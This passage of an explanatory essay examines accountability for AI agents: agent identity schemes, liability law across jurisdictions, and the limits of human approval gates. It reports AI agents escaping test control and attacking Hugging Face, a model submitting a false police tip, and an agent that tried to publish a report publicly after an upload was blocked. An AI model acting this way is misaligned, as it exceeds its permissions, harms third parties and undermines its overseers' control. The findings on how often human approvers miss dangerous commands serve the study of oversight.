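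It is simpler for the other party to keep its own evidence. If the agent signs its order and the supplier saves it, the furniture maker can't erase the record by deleting its own copy. *Accountable yet Anonymous AI Agents*, the July 2026 paper on China's identity scheme, calls the set of actions that leave such evidence the "accountability surface". A system might record one proof of identity per session, one per request, or a signature on every message. Finer records make more actions traceable, but they let a service assemble a fuller history of each agent.

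A signed order shows what the agent bought but not why. In *Designing for Accountable Agents*, Cranefield says that an agent should record the relevant facts at each decision, the options it considered, its reasons for choosing one, and the result. Some laws also require companies to keep logs. But it is hard to know beforehand which facts will be relevant. If the price of veneer doubled an hour before the agent placed the £4,000 order, the log explains the cost only if the agent saved the price it saw.

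### Which of these systems exist?

Companies already sell systems that identify agents, while the schemes meant to work across many organisations are mostly newer.

| System | What it supplies | Status in mid-2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Access tokens and bank identity checks | A link from a request to an account at one service | In wide use |
| Platforms from Okta, Ping Identity, Descope and authID | A register of agents, each tied to a human or company sponsor | On sale |
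| Signed delegation chains (South and colleagues) | Proof of who authorised an agent | Research proposal |
| Agent Name Service | A directory for finding and checking agents | Draft at the Internet Engineering Task Force, a standards body |
| China's national system | A link from an agent to a verified person or company | Built, with public launch planned for the third quarter |

The evidence for the commercial platforms comes from their vendors, so it shows which platforms companies can buy but not how many agents use them. A supplier that relies on one of these platforms also trusts that the vendor has properly checked the sponsor's identity.

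### Could something else replace tracing?

*Accountable yet Anonymous AI Agents* argues that three popular alternatives, transparency, reputation and prevention, are useful but can't replace attribution after the fact, and that only attribution has legal force. Transparency lets people watch everything an anonymous agent does, but it doesn't give them anyone to sue. A bad reputation may warn future suppliers, but it doesn't compensate the one already harmed. Prevention never stops every harm, and someone still has to trace those that get through.

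A supplier needs the operator's name to sue, but may not need it if it mainly wants its £4,000 back. A marketplace could require whoever runs an agent to lodge a deposit before trading, and pay the supplier from it without revealing the operator's name. The deposit would have to be large enough to cover the loss, and it wouldn't explain what went wrong.

### Anonymous until a court asks

A small business may not want every platform and supplier to know which agents it runs. China's system is meant to keep this information from them while still letting a court obtain it. It uses split-knowledge binding, which divides the link between an agent and a person into two halves held by different government bodies.

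A person proves their identity, partly through a face scan, to a service run by the Ministry of Public Security. The ministry gives the State Information Center, a separate body, a reference number but no name. The Center links that number to the agent's public key and issues a credential. Whenever a service requires proof, the agent uses the credential to show that it is linked to a verified person, and the service keeps the proof. For a company, a business registry verifies identity instead of the ministry.

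| Who | What they know |
|---|---|
| The veneer supplier | Which agent placed the order |
| State Information Center | Which reference number belongs to the agent |
| Ministry of Public Security | Which person belongs to the number |
| A legal authority, after two separate orders | All of the above |

A thief who steals only one of the two government databases can't match agents to people. But the separation depends on rules. Both bodies belong to the same state, and nothing technical stops them from answering an improper request. The system doesn't notify the person traced, and no inspector can currently combine the two bodies' logs to review a complete trace. Under a threshold scheme, several key holders would have to cooperate to identify anyone. *Accountable yet Anonymous AI Agents* concedes that this would resist abuse better, although the state would probably appoint the key holders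 too. The paper's lead author runs a company with a stake in the joint venture that operates the system, so these concessions make the paper more credible. But it was written before the launch and contains no operating data.

The anonymity also harms victims. The supplier can't find out for itself who owes it money, and persuading an authority to start a trace may not be worthwhile for £4,000. A platform can't ban a dishonest operator either, because the operator can come back with a new agent. The Center can block all of one person's agents without knowing who the person is, but only when a government agency formally asks. Nobody has yet settled how that person could appeal.

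### The wrong person at the end of the trail

Suppose a fraudster pays a student £100 to pass the face scan and register 50 agents. Every signature is valid and both government bodies do their jobs, but the trace ends at the student, a straw principal who has no money and doesn't know what the agents did. *Accountable yet Anonymous AI Agents* predicts that this will happen, because every real-name registration system has produced a black market in verified accounts.

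China's system makes the fraud cheaper because it checks each person only once, however many agents they register. Repeating the face scan for every agent would raise the fraudster's costs, but it would also annoy honest users, and a student might well sit through 50 scans for more money. Finding the fraudster takes ordinary detective work, such as tracing the £100 back to whoever paid it.

### Where the trail breaks

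People who run agents on their own computers can usually avoid registering them. China's system has no central platform that runs the agents, and registration is voluntary, so people will feel pressure to register only if services turn unregistered agents away. A service that also has human customers must first tell agents from humans, and Chan and colleagues point out that CAPTCHAs, the puzzles meant to do this, are unreliable. An unregistered agent that filled in the veneer supplier's web form like any other customer would leave little more than a bank account and an internet address to trace it by.

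Credentials can also be stolen. A thief who copies the agent's private key can send the supplier a validly signed order in the furniture maker's name. The signature narrows the search to whoever had access to the key, but it doesn't show whether the thief or the agent signed the order. Cancelling the credential quickly limits the damage. In China's system, a cancelled credential stops working the next time a service checks it.

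An agent may share its key with the helper agents it starts, as China's system allows, and a trace then leads only to the group. That is enough to identify the furniture maker but not the helper that chose the wrong veneer. If a helper belongs to another company, tracing the action further depends on whether that company kept records. Some actions, such as giving bad advice over the phone, leave no signed record, so investigators have to rely on ordinary evidence.

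Requiring every agent to identify itself would close some of these gaps but could greatly reduce privacy. Chan and colleagues warn that less anonymity could put people in danger and discourage whistleblowers. A leaked history of an agent's activity would also help attackers pick valuable targets and plant malicious instructions on websites the agent often visits.

Reference numbers only partly protect privacy. An agent in China's system has the same public identifier everywhere, so services could pool their records. An agent that books one household's dentist and plumber soon reveals the household's identity. It seems sensible to require identification for payments and contracts but not for reading public web pages.

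### The false tip in Philadelphia

A company that can trace its system's actions may still fail to notice one that needs tracing. At 11:27 p.m. on 18 July 2026, Anthropic's model Claude Haiku 4.5 filled in a form on a Philadelphia police website about unsolved murders. It falsely claimed to recall seeing someone "matching the description" near the street named on the page. According to ABC News' *Anthropic AI model made false tip in unsolved Philly murder* (2026), the model was making up example tasks and carrying them out on randomly selected web pages. Its instructions prohibited logging in, entering personal data and making purchases, but not submitting forms.

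Anthropic discovered the false tip on 28 September, 72 days after Claude submitted it, and told the police nine days later, on 7 October. The police called the delay "unacceptable". Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip on a Philadelphia unsolved* (2026) reports that they had not known about the tip until then, but found it in their records, marked as spam. It had never reached the investigators, so it probably did little harm.

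Both sides therefore had records of the tip, and once Anthropic looked, it could connect the tip to its model. An agent identifier on the form could have shown the police whom to call on 19 July, but only if someone had read the message in the spam folder. A daily check of Anthropic's logs for submitted forms might have worked better. Tracing an action quickly matters most when someone can still undo it. If the model had bought oak with a seven-day right of return, that right would have expired more than ten weeks before the seller heard from Anthropic.

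### Agents that question each other

Agents might notice such problems sooner if they could ask each other for explanations. Cranefield divides this kind of accountability into three phases. First an agent reports what it did, then a questioner (a person or another agent) challenges the report, and finally the questioner reaches a judgement and may order a remedy.

*Accountability for Practical Reasoning Agents*, an earlier paper by Cranefield, Oren and Vasconcelos, sets out what an agent would need in order to be accountable. It must recognise what others expect of it, keep enough information to answer later questions, and defend its reasoning in a longer exchange. If that exchange shows that its decisions were bad, it must be able to change how it makes them. It must also take people's values into account if its actions affect them.

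Cranefield illustrates the idea with a fictional earthquake. A robot delivers medical supplies hours late, and the human operator asks why. The robot had made way for a rescue robot and then met an obstacle that wasn't on its map. It hadn't requested a new map because its rules allowed that only when the old one was at least a day old, and this one was two hours old. The operator changes the limit to one hour and postpones the mapping drones' maintenance so that they can fly more often. A few days later several drones break down, and the operator has to explain that decision to a supervisor.

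The robot's answers reveal a bad rule that a log of its movements would not have shown. This robot can report exactly which rule it applied because its rules are written down. Shavit and colleagues warned that an agent built on a language model may invent its reasons, so the questioner has to check them against the log. Questioning also takes time. In Cranefield's example, holding a taxi driver to account for arriving 31 minutes late may bring compensation if the passenger missed an expensive flight, but in many cases the effort outweighs the benefit. Cranefield also notes that past inquiries have often left organisations with more bureaucracy.

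Cranefield offers a research agenda, not a working system, but some of the questions would be simple to automate. The veneer supplier's agent could ask for the manager's signed authorisation before anyone cut the wood, while a refund would still be easy. If the payment still went wrong, the purchasing agent could help explain what happened, but the supplier would need the furniture maker to pay.

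## Who does the law hold liable?

The veneer supplier's right to payment is mostly a matter of contract, and a company that lets an agent place orders normally has to pay for them. Liability for injuries is harder to determine because the victim may have several grounds for a claim, each with its own requirements.

Suppose the furniture maker, an English company, also sells a motorized bed that folds into the wall. Customers control it through an AI agent that another firm developed. Aoife, a customer in Dublin, tells the agent to put the bed away once her children are up. The children get up, and the agent folds the bed while Aoife is still in it. The bed breaks her wrist and crushes a laptop she uses only for work and a tablet that holds the only copies of her family photos.

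### Four grounds for a claim

| Ground | What Aoife must prove | Who pays |
|---|---|---|
| Negligence | Someone who owed her a duty of care failed to take reasonable care, and this caused her injury | The careless party |
| Vicarious liability | An employee committed a legal wrong, such as negligence, in the course of their work | The employer |
| Strict liability | The harm came from something the rule covers | Whoever the rule names |
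| Product liability | The product was defective, and the defect caused her injury | The manufacturer, and sometimes an importer or seller |

In a negligence claim, Aoife might argue that a careful company would have fitted a weight sensor or tested the agent with somebody in the bed. This is hard to prove when the company holds the test records. Her claim fails if the company tested the bed properly and no reasonable test would have found the fault.

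Vicarious liability would help her if a technician had carelessly disconnected the sensor during installation. The company would have to pay even if its managers had done everything right. But an AI agent isn't a legal person, so it can't commit the wrong that the employer would answer for. Courts could treat agents like employees by analogy, but they would then have to decide which actions belong to an agent's job. In July 2026, as KQED noted, OpenAI had told its models to hack but not to break into another company's servers. A court might see the models' attack on Hugging Face as a bad way of doing the assigned job or as something outside it.

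In many countries, strict liability makes the keeper of a tiger pay for the harm it does, however strong the cage was. Neither the EU nor the UK has a general rule of this kind for AI agents. Product liability is a narrower form of strict liability, under which even a careful manufacturer must pay if its product was defective.

### The EU's new product rules

The European Parliament and Council's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024) explicitly counts software as a product. It applies to products that reach the market or enter service after 8 December 2026. (A correction in May 2026 changed the date from 9 December.) The previous directive, from 1985, still covers older products.

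Under the new rules, a product is defective if it lacks the safety that people have a right to expect. Aoife still has to prove the defect, the damage and the link between them, but the court presumes a defect if the product obviously malfunctions in ordinary use. If the harm is typical of that defect, the court also presumes that the defect caused it. The manufacturer can try to rebut both presumptions.

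If the malfunction had been less obvious, Aoife could have asked the court to make the company disclose its evidence, once she had shown that her claim was plausible. If the company refused, the court would presume a defect. If the case were still too complex to prove, she would need to show only that a defect was likely. Under the directive's recitals, in the Council of the EU's version, a claimant doesn't have to explain an AI system's characteristics to benefit from this rule. A company with poor logs might have little to disclose, and so little evidence to rebut a presumption.

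Aoife can claim the whole sum from the furniture maker or, if the agent was defective, from its developer. Whichever pays can try to recover a share from the other. Because the furniture maker is outside the EU, she can also claim from the business that imported the bed. The sales contract cannot take these rights away.

A manufacturer that still controls a product's software updates can't escape liability merely because the software changed after the sale. A hacker's involvement doesn't reduce what the manufacturer owes for a defective product either. The manufacturer does have a defence if the best scientific and technical knowledge available would not have revealed the defect. This is much harder to prove than its own engineers' ignorance, but the defence could still cover some of the unforeseeable harms that worried Matthias. Countries may remove it, and Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability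 Directive* (2026) reports that Finland will continue to exclude it.

The directive covers only some kinds of damage. Aoife can claim for her wrist, the wages she loses because of it, the tablet and the photos, but not for the laptop, because she used it only for work. The hotel whose drawing leaked can claim nothing under the directive, which compensates only natural persons and doesn't list the leak of a secret as damage. The hotel would have to rely on its contract or on other national law.

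The directive also doesn't cover purely financial losses caused by an agent. ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026) contrasts the directive with a warning from JPMorgan Chase on 13 October that customers who give an agent their login details would bear such losses. An agent that empties a savings account may therefore do more harm than Aoife's bed without giving the victim a claim against the agent's manufacturer under these rules.

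Each country also has to write the directive into its own law. According to Reed Smith, only Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania had finished by late summer 2026. *Neues Produkthaftungsrecht* (Nicolas, 2026) describes the new rules for apps and AI that apply in Germany from 9 December. *Neue Produkthaftung* (Januschewsky, 2026) reported on 4 December that Austria did not yet have a government bill in parliament.

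Ireland had not published a draft by late summer either. A victim generally can't enforce a directive directly against a private company, so if Ireland is late, Aoife will have to rely on existing Irish law. Irish courts must interpret that law in line with the directive as far as possible, but they can't rewrite it.

### What the AI Liability Directive would have added

The European Commission proposed a separate AI Liability Directive in 2022 to help victims who had to prove fault. It would have let courts order disclosure of evidence about high-risk AI systems and, under certain conditions, presume that a defendant's fault had caused the system's output. The Commission withdrew the proposal in 2025.

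In October 2026 members of the European Parliament argued over whether to bring back AI liability rules. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Von der Leyen’s centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* that Socialists and Greens want AI companies to be liable for harm as other manufacturers are, while the centre-right thinks the AI Act is enough. The centre-right's argument is weak with regard to victims, because the AI Act regulates how companies build and use AI but doesn't entitle anyone to damages.

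In *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?*, Jahangir (2026) discusses a more specific gap, harm during testing, with a member of the parliament and a policy researcher. A manufacturer isn't liable under the product rules if it proves that it never put the product on the market or into service. Hugging Face would probably get no compensation under these rules for the July attack, both because it is a company and because the agents were experimental.

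### Logs and human oversight

The AI Act requires high-risk systems, such as those that sort job applications or assess credit, to log events automatically. Companies that use these systems must generally keep any logs they control for at least six months. They must also assign people to oversee the systems, and each system must be designed so that those people can stop it or override or reverse its output. Reversing an output doesn't always undo its effects. For example, a manager can overturn the rejection of a job applicant, but this achieves little if somebody else has already started the job.

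None of these duties applies yet. An amendment that took effect on 27 July 2026 postponed them, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*. The duties for stand-alone high-risk systems now start on 2 December 2027 instead of 2 August 2026. Those for systems inside products such as medical devices start on 2 August 2028 (Leaseurope, 2026).

The AI Act may then help victims indirectly. Under the product liability rules, a court presumes a defect if the product did not meet a mandatory safety requirement meant to prevent the kind of harm the victim suffered.

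### Cars in Britain, excuses in California

The UK's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 moves responsibility for driving from the person in the seat to a company. When an authorised car is driving itself, that person, the "user-in-charge", is generally immune from prosecution for how it drives, such as for speeding. An "authorised self-driving entity", typically the car's manufacturer or software developer, must ensure that the car meets the required standard, and regulators can fine the company or suspend its authorisation. The user must still take over when the car gives a proper signal to do so. The government plans to bring the full scheme into force in the second half of 2027.

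A 2018 Act covers compensation separately. When an automated car causes a crash while driving itself, the car's insurer pays the victim and can then try to recover the money from the manufacturer. The victim doesn't need to know whether a sensor, an update or a programmer was at fault.

California's AB 316, in force since 1 January 2026, does much less. It bars anyone who developed, modified or used an AI system from defending a claim by arguing that "the artificial intelligence autonomously caused the harm". Defendants may still argue that they didn't cause the harm, that they couldn't have foreseen it, or that somebody else was partly at fault. The statute creates no new right to compensation, so if Aoife lived in Los Angeles and sued for negligence, she would still have to prove that somebody had been careless.

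### Moffatt v. Air Canada

Before AB 316, an airline had already tried a similar excuse. In November 2022 Jake Moffatt's grandmother died, and Moffatt asked a chatbot on Air Canada's website about reduced fares for bereaved passengers. The chatbot replied that customers could apply for the discount up to 90 days after buying a ticket. It also linked to a page with the airline's actual policy, which didn't allow requests after travel. Moffatt bought two flights for CA$1,630.36, and Air Canada later refused the discount.

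In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), the Civil Resolution Tribunal treated Moffatt's claim as one of negligent misrepresentation. He had to show that Air Canada owed him a duty of care, that its statement was wrong or misleading, that it made the statement negligently, that he reasonably relied on it, and that this caused him a loss. Air Canada argued that it wasn't liable for what its chatbot told customers. The tribunal member, Christopher Rivers, took this to mean that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, and called it "a remarkable submission". He found that the chatbot was simply part of the website and that customers had no reason to check one part of the site against another.

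Air Canada had to pay $650.88 in damages, the difference between what Moffatt paid and what the discounted flights would have cost. Interest and fees brought the total to $812.02.

The ruling is a weak precedent, and Business Law Today points out that it isn't a court decision. Air Canada gave no information about how its chatbot worked and didn't produce the contract terms it relied on, so a company that supplied this evidence might do better. Rivers also found that the airline had failed to take reasonable care, but didn't examine how it had tested the chatbot. If other tribunals also infer carelessness from a wrong answer, negligence law will make companies almost strictly liable for what their chatbots tell customers.

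Juries have also divided liability between a person and a manufacturer. In August 2025 a federal jury in Florida found a Tesla driver 67 per cent responsible for a fatal crash in 2019 and Tesla 33 per cent. The driver was using Autopilot and had looked down for a dropped phone. The jury awarded compensation and $200 million in punitive damages, which are meant to punish the defendant and deter others.

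### What California alleges against OpenAI

On 16 November 2026, California sued OpenAI over its agents' attack on Hugging Face. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* calls the attack "entirely foreseeable" because OpenAI allegedly used a flawed environment, without proper oversight, to test models it knew were dangerous. It also alleges that OpenAI ignored or missed earlier signs that agents had escaped, and that it admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing.

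No court has ruled on any of this. Boone (2026) reports in *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* that OpenAI's spokesperson replied that the suit singles out one company for a problem every major AI lab has identified. The spokesperson added that OpenAI had strengthened its safeguards and published detailed reports since the attack.

California relies on its unfair competition law and on public nuisance, which covers conditions that harm or endanger the community. It wants a judge to order OpenAI to change its practices, give up any profits from those practices and pay civil penalties. Such a case can deter a company and force it to explain itself, but its main purpose isn't to compensate Hugging Face.

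OpenAI also faces suits from at least eight other states, mostly over harm that ChatGPT allegedly did to children and other users. Those suits concern what a chatbot told people, so they will reveal less about liability for agents that act on their own.

### When does the law require an undo?

Most of these rules lead to payment, but some give a person the right to reverse a transaction. The US Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, which every state except New York has adopted, lets an individual cancel a transaction they made by mistake with another party's automated system if the system offered no chance to correct the error. Someone who typed 100 chairs instead of 10 could cancel the order, for example. The buyer must report the mistake promptly, take reasonable steps to return the goods, and not have benefited from them. Britain's e-commerce regulations of 2002 also let a customer cancel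 if the seller provided no way to spot and correct typing errors.

These rules protect people from other parties' machines, but they don't let a company cancel an order because its own agent made a mistake. If the furniture maker's agent orders 100 tonnes of oak instead of 10, the company must usually rely on the general law of mistake, which helps mainly if the seller knew or should have known that something was wrong. The United Nations' 2024 Model Law on Automated Contracting has a similar optional rule. When a system takes an action that its operator could not reasonably have expected, the other party can't rely on that action if they knew or should have known that the operator didn't expect it.

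Mistaken payments are easier to recover. If an agent pays Bob $500 twice, Bob normally has to return the second payment, though he may have a defence if he spent the money in good faith on something he wouldn't otherwise have bought. Even a clear mistake can take years to correct. In August 2020 Citibank meant to send Revlon's lenders about $8 million in interest and sent them almost $900 million. Some lenders kept about $500 million of it. A judge ruled in 2021 that they could keep the money, but an appeals court overturned the decision in 2022.

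Stock exchanges can cancel trades at clearly mistaken prices, but they set limits in advance because other traders rely on completed deals. After the flash crash of May 2010, exchanges cancelled more than 20,000 trades at prices that differed from earlier ones by at least 60 per cent. In 2012, faulty software at the trading firm Knight Capital sent millions of unintended orders in 45 minutes. The exchanges cancelled trades in only six stocks, and Knight lost more than $460 million.

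A company that reverses a trade without the right to do so can become liable. In April 2017, a fault at Quoine, a cryptocurrency exchange in Singapore, caused other customers' accounts to buy ether from B2C2, a trading firm, at about 250 times the market price. Quoine reversed the trades the next day, although its terms described completed trades as irreversible. Singapore's Court of Appeal held in 2020 that the reversal broke the contract.

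Quoine had argued that B2C2 should have known the price was a mistake. Since only programs made the trades, the majority asked what B2C2's programmer knew when writing the software, and found no knowledge that would invalidate the trades. One judge, Jonathan Mance, dissented, arguing that anyone watching the trades would have recognised the error at once. The majority's test suits a program that follows fixed rules, as B2C2's did. It would be much less useful for an agent that chooses its own prices, because the programmer may have had no particular price in mind.

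### Is it enough to name a payer?

The law can hold someone liable who did nothing wrong, such as an insurer that pays for a crash or the importer who pays for Aoife's wrist. It can also excuse someone whom others would blame. A user-in-charge who sees a self-driving car heading for a cyclist and has time to brake but doesn't may have committed no driving offence if the car never issued a request to take over.

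Under List's proposal to transfer liability, an arrangement of this kind is enough to permit a high-stakes system. The case for it is practical. Aoife gets her money without waiting for a court to establish what each engineer knew, even if everyone took reasonable care and nobody is to blame. The companies also have a reason to make the next bed safer.

Sparrow objects that victims can be paid without learning who decided to harm them and why. Payment can also turn an injury into an ordinary business cost. Suppose a weight sensor costs €30 a bed and the company expects to sell 10,000 beds. Without sensors, it expects five injuries like Aoife's, at €25,000 each. The sensors would cost €300,000 and the injuries only €125,000, so a company that considers only its liability will leave the sensors out. Some economists would accept this result if the €25,000 covered everything the victim lost.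 But most people would blame managers who left out a €30 sensor knowing that about five customers would be hurt.

Strict liability still lets people act on that blame. The EU directive leaves other legal claims in place, so Aoife could also sue for negligence, and some legal systems allow punitive damages or prosecution for serious misconduct. These require evidence of what the managers knew, which may stay in the company's files if the company pays quickly. Naming who pays is therefore enough to compensate Aoife, and nothing more is needed if the injury was a true accident, but it can't establish whether the injury was an accident.

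## Does human approval of irreversible actions secure accountability?

It would have been better to stop the bed than to pay Aoife for her broken wrist. The usual compromise is to let a system take reversible actions alone and require human approval for everything else. This also seems to provide accountability, because the log records who approved each irreversible action. Suppose the furniture maker had required approval, and the purchasing manager had clicked "approve" on the email that took the hotel's drawing to Martin. The hotel would know whom to ask, but the manager might truthfully reply that the screen showed only "Send email?"

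### What an approver needs

An approver can be responsible for an action only if they have information, time, competence, the authority to refuse and a real alternative. The manager needs to see that the drawing is confidential and that the address is outside the company, have enough time to look Martin up, and understand why the hotel would object. The manager has the authority to refuse if nobody will punish a refusal and the agent will obey it. A real alternative is another way to get the job done, such as asking a colleague to deliver the drawing by hand.

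If the manager had all five and clicked without reading, the leak is largely the manager's fault. If one was missing, much of the fault lies with whoever could have supplied it, such as the developer who left the address off the screen.

The authority to refuse is easy to overlook. Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed 115 about the permissions they give AI agents. Their paper, *Let the Agent Do It?*, recommends that tools distinguish rejecting one action from rejecting a whole approach, because an agent denied a single step may look for another route to the same result. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes a case at the company in which an agent failed to upload a report to an internal drive, then tried to publish it on a public code-sharing site before an automated check stopped it.

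### How often do people check?

Many approval requests lack the information an approver needs. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analysed 290 reports of agents mishandling files and found that user review contributed to 105 of them. In 31, the request showed a command but not its effect. For example, "python3 setup.py" runs whatever code is in setup.py, so a user can't tell from the request what will happen. In 80, the request was approved automatically, often because the user had turned requests off to avoid answering hundreds in a session.

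Even people who check an agent's code carefully may not check its actions. Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026), in *From Delegation to Action Approval*, surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents. Of those who carefully reviewed most or all of the agent's code, 61 per cent often approved at least one type of action without close review, compared with 67 per cent of the others, a difference small enough to be due to chance. Knowing about the risks didn't seem to make developers more careful either. Of those who knew of a security or privacy problem involving agents, 70 per cent often approved at least one type of action this way, compared with 43 per cent of those who didn't. This difference remained when Wu and colleagues adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents, which matters because heavy users may both hear of more problems and approve more carelessly.

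Records of use, which don't rely on self-reports, support the survey findings. Anthropic reports that users of Claude Code, its coding agent, approve 97 per cent of permission requests. That alone doesn't prove carelessness, since most requests are probably harmless. For a better test, Anthropic paid 1,053 professional testers to work on coding tasks and, partway through each session, replaced one request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6 per cent) refused it, while an automated check blocked 937 of the same commands (89 per cent).

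The testers caught about 17 per cent of dangerous commands early in a session, but only about 5 per cent after 50 or more requests. This decline is approval fatigue, in which people pay less attention as requests pile up. But fatigue can't be the main reason they missed dangerous commands, because they missed about five in six even when they were fresh.

Anthropic sells the automated check, and the testers had less reason to be careful than someone working on their own company's database. The 89 per cent is also hard to judge without knowing how many harmless commands the check would have blocked, since a check that blocked everything would score 100 per cent. These are good reasons not to assume the 13.6 per cent holds in every office, but weaker reasons to think that most approvers would have caught the command.

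People without a software background did better in a simulation of everyday tasks, though not well. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, had 113 people supervise an agent through a day of 18 actions, such as answering emails and arranging a trip. Seven actions went beyond the task, such as reading the user's private messages or buying a $25 lounge pass. One group was asked to approve each action. In a second group, a model let some actions through and referred the rest to the user. A third group wrote rules beforehand, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four kinds of action.

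| Who decides | Requests per person | Unassigned actions approved when asked | Unassigned actions blocked overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| User, every time | 18.0 | 40.3% | 59.6% |
| Model first, then user | 10.0 | 46.1% | 53.9% |
| User's own rules | 10.9 | 66.8% | 39.6% |

Nearly everyone in the first group approved a call to the airport to confirm a flight, an action many people might have welcomed. Excluding that call, the group's approval rate for unassigned actions falls to 32 per cent. People in this group spent an average of about eight seconds on each decision.

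The third group's result is more surprising. Its members chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, which postponed most decisions, and then approved two-thirds of the unassigned actions they were asked about. They still felt about as much in control as the other groups. Yan added people to the third group after the initial random assignment, so the comparison between groups is less reliable than the approval rates.

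### When a mistake looks like success

Automation bias is the tendency to accept what an automated system recommends instead of looking for other evidence. Lisanne Bainbridge described a related problem in the 1980s. People who supervise automated work no longer practise it, so they lose the skills they need to step in when the automation fails.

Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026), in *Looks Fine to Me*, studied 36 people doing programming tasks with a coding agent. The agent produced correct code, code that visibly failed its checks, or code that passed its checks but had a silent defect. Participants readily spotted the visible failures but often missed the silent defects while remaining highly confident. Some ran only generic checks, and others found evidence of the defect but misread it.

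An email to the wrong Martin is a silent defect because the name in the address line is plausible, the right file is attached and no error message appears. The manager's confidence in approving it would therefore be weak evidence that they had checked the recipient.

Experienced users may be replacing approval with monitoring. According to Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), new users of Claude Code let it run without any approvals in about 20 per cent of sessions, while users with 750 sessions do so in over 40 per cent. But experienced users also interrupt the agent more often, in about 9 per cent of turns compared with 5 per cent for newer users, which Anthropic interprets as a sign that they are still watching. Monitoring works well when a long task starts to go wrong, but it doesn't give a user time to stop an action that takes a second, such as sending an email.

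### The moral crumple zone

A person who barely controls a system can still be blamed for what it does. Elish (2019), in *Moral Crumple Zones*, named this after the part of a car that crumples in a crash to protect the driver. A moral crumple zone instead protects the technological system, at the expense of the nearest human operator.

Slate's *Why do blame humans when automation fails?* (2016) notes that software controls almost everything a modern aircraft does for most of a flight, but US regulations and courts hold the pilots responsible for its operation throughout. An approval gate can also make a person responsible for actions that software mostly controls, even if nobody intended that. For example, a log might record that a purchasing manager clicked "approve" at ten o'clock, but not that it was the ninetieth request of the morning.

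The 2018 crash in Tempe, Arizona, is a hard test of the idea that human approval secures accountability. On the evening of 18 March, a self-driving Uber test car struck and killed Elaine Herzberg as she walked her bicycle across the road. Rafaela Vasquez was in the driver's seat to take over if necessary. Police concluded that Vasquez had been watching *The Voice*, according to WNYC's *Feds Say Self-Driving Uber SUV Did Not Recognize Jaywalking Pedestrian*.

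The car detected Herzberg about six seconds before impact. Its designers hadn't allowed for pedestrians crossing outside a crosswalk, and it failed to predict her path. KJZZ (2018), citing investigators' preliminary findings, reported that the system recognised the need for emergency braking only 1.3 seconds before impact and that Uber hadn't designed it to alert the driver. Just Auto reported that Uber had also disabled emergency braking while the computer was driving. At 43 miles an hour the car covered about 25 metres in that time, so even an immediate alarm would have come too late for most drivers to stop.

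The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) concluded in its final report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), that the probable cause was Vasquez's failure to watch the road because she was looking at her phone. It also blamed Uber for poor risk assessment, ineffective supervision of its drivers and too little protection against automation complacency, the loss of attention that comes from watching a machine that usually works. Uber had cut the crew from two people to one, and it rarely reviewed the recordings of its drivers.

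Prosecutors decided in 2019 that they had no basis for charging Uber. They charged Vasquez with negligent homicide in 2020. In July 2023 she pleaded guilty to endangerment, and the judge sentenced her to three years' supervised probation.

Vasquez was not a helpless operator. She had a steering wheel, a brake pedal and a view of the road, and the NTSB concluded that an attentive driver would probably have had time to avoid the crash or make it less severe, so there was some basis for blaming her. The case fits Elish's idea better in its outcome, since Vasquez was the only one punished under criminal law. Uber had given her a job in which inattention was predictable, then removed the colleague who might have noticed it. Her plea settled what she did wrong but did not address the company's decisions.

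### The strike on a school in Minab

Much less is known about the role of human approval in a far deadlier case. In the US-Israeli war on Iran, which began on 28 February 2026, Palantir's AI-enabled Maven system helped strike more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours. One strike killed about 120 children at a school in Minab. According to Newsweek's *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (November 2026), press reports citing US officials blame outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and over-reliance on AI. The Pentagon had not released its findings by 26 November.

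Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault, according to *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* (Outlook India, September 2026). Maven reportedly ran Anthropic's Claude at the time of the strike. *Anthropic's CEO says he doesn't know if Claude was used* (The Next Web, June 2026) reports that chief executive Dario Amodei said a human makes the final decision and that he did not know what role, if any, Claude had in the strike.

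Even if a human made the final decision, that person may have lacked what a responsible approval requires. If the target file was out of date, someone could have studied it carefully and still approved the strike. If the approver ignored warnings, that person bears much more of the blame than if someone else had ignored them earlier. The number of targets isn't enough to judge this, because it doesn't show how many people worked on them, when they started or how long anyone spent on the school.

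Blame could fall in the wrong place here. The officer who gave the final approval might become a moral crumple zone, taking the blame for a faulty process. Or people who failed to update the intelligence or chose to disregard a warning might escape blame because their decisions are described as "over-reliance on AI". A useful inquiry would have to publish what the approver saw, which warnings reached them, and whether they could have delayed the strike to check.

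### Fewer gates

One response is to ask people for approval less often, so that they can attend to the requests that matter. This may be possible, because when Anthropic had Claude assess almost a million actions by agents using its models, only 0.8 per cent appeared irreversible. But the number of requests depends heavily on the definition of "irreversible". In Waghmare and Sufi's replay, classifying tools by reversibility still produced 1,904 requests in 1,209 harmless runs.

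Fewer gates also means that some mistakes never reach one. The share of mistakes that a gate stops is

share stopped = share that reach the gate × share the approver catches there

Suppose the purchasing manager has to approve each of the agent's 2,000 monthly emails and, like Anthropic's testers, catches about 14 per cent of the mistakes. The company could instead hold only emails that send an attachment to a new address. If half the mistakes are in these emails, the manager has to catch more than 28 per cent of them to stop more mistakes overall than before. A rested manager who performed like a fresh tester would catch only 17 per cent of them, and so would stop fewer. The company would therefore also have to improve what the manager sees, for instance by replacing "Send email?" with "This drawing belongs to the hotel. Martin has never received email from us". If that raised the catch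 rate to 80 per cent, the manager would stop 40 per cent of all mistakes while reading far fewer emails.

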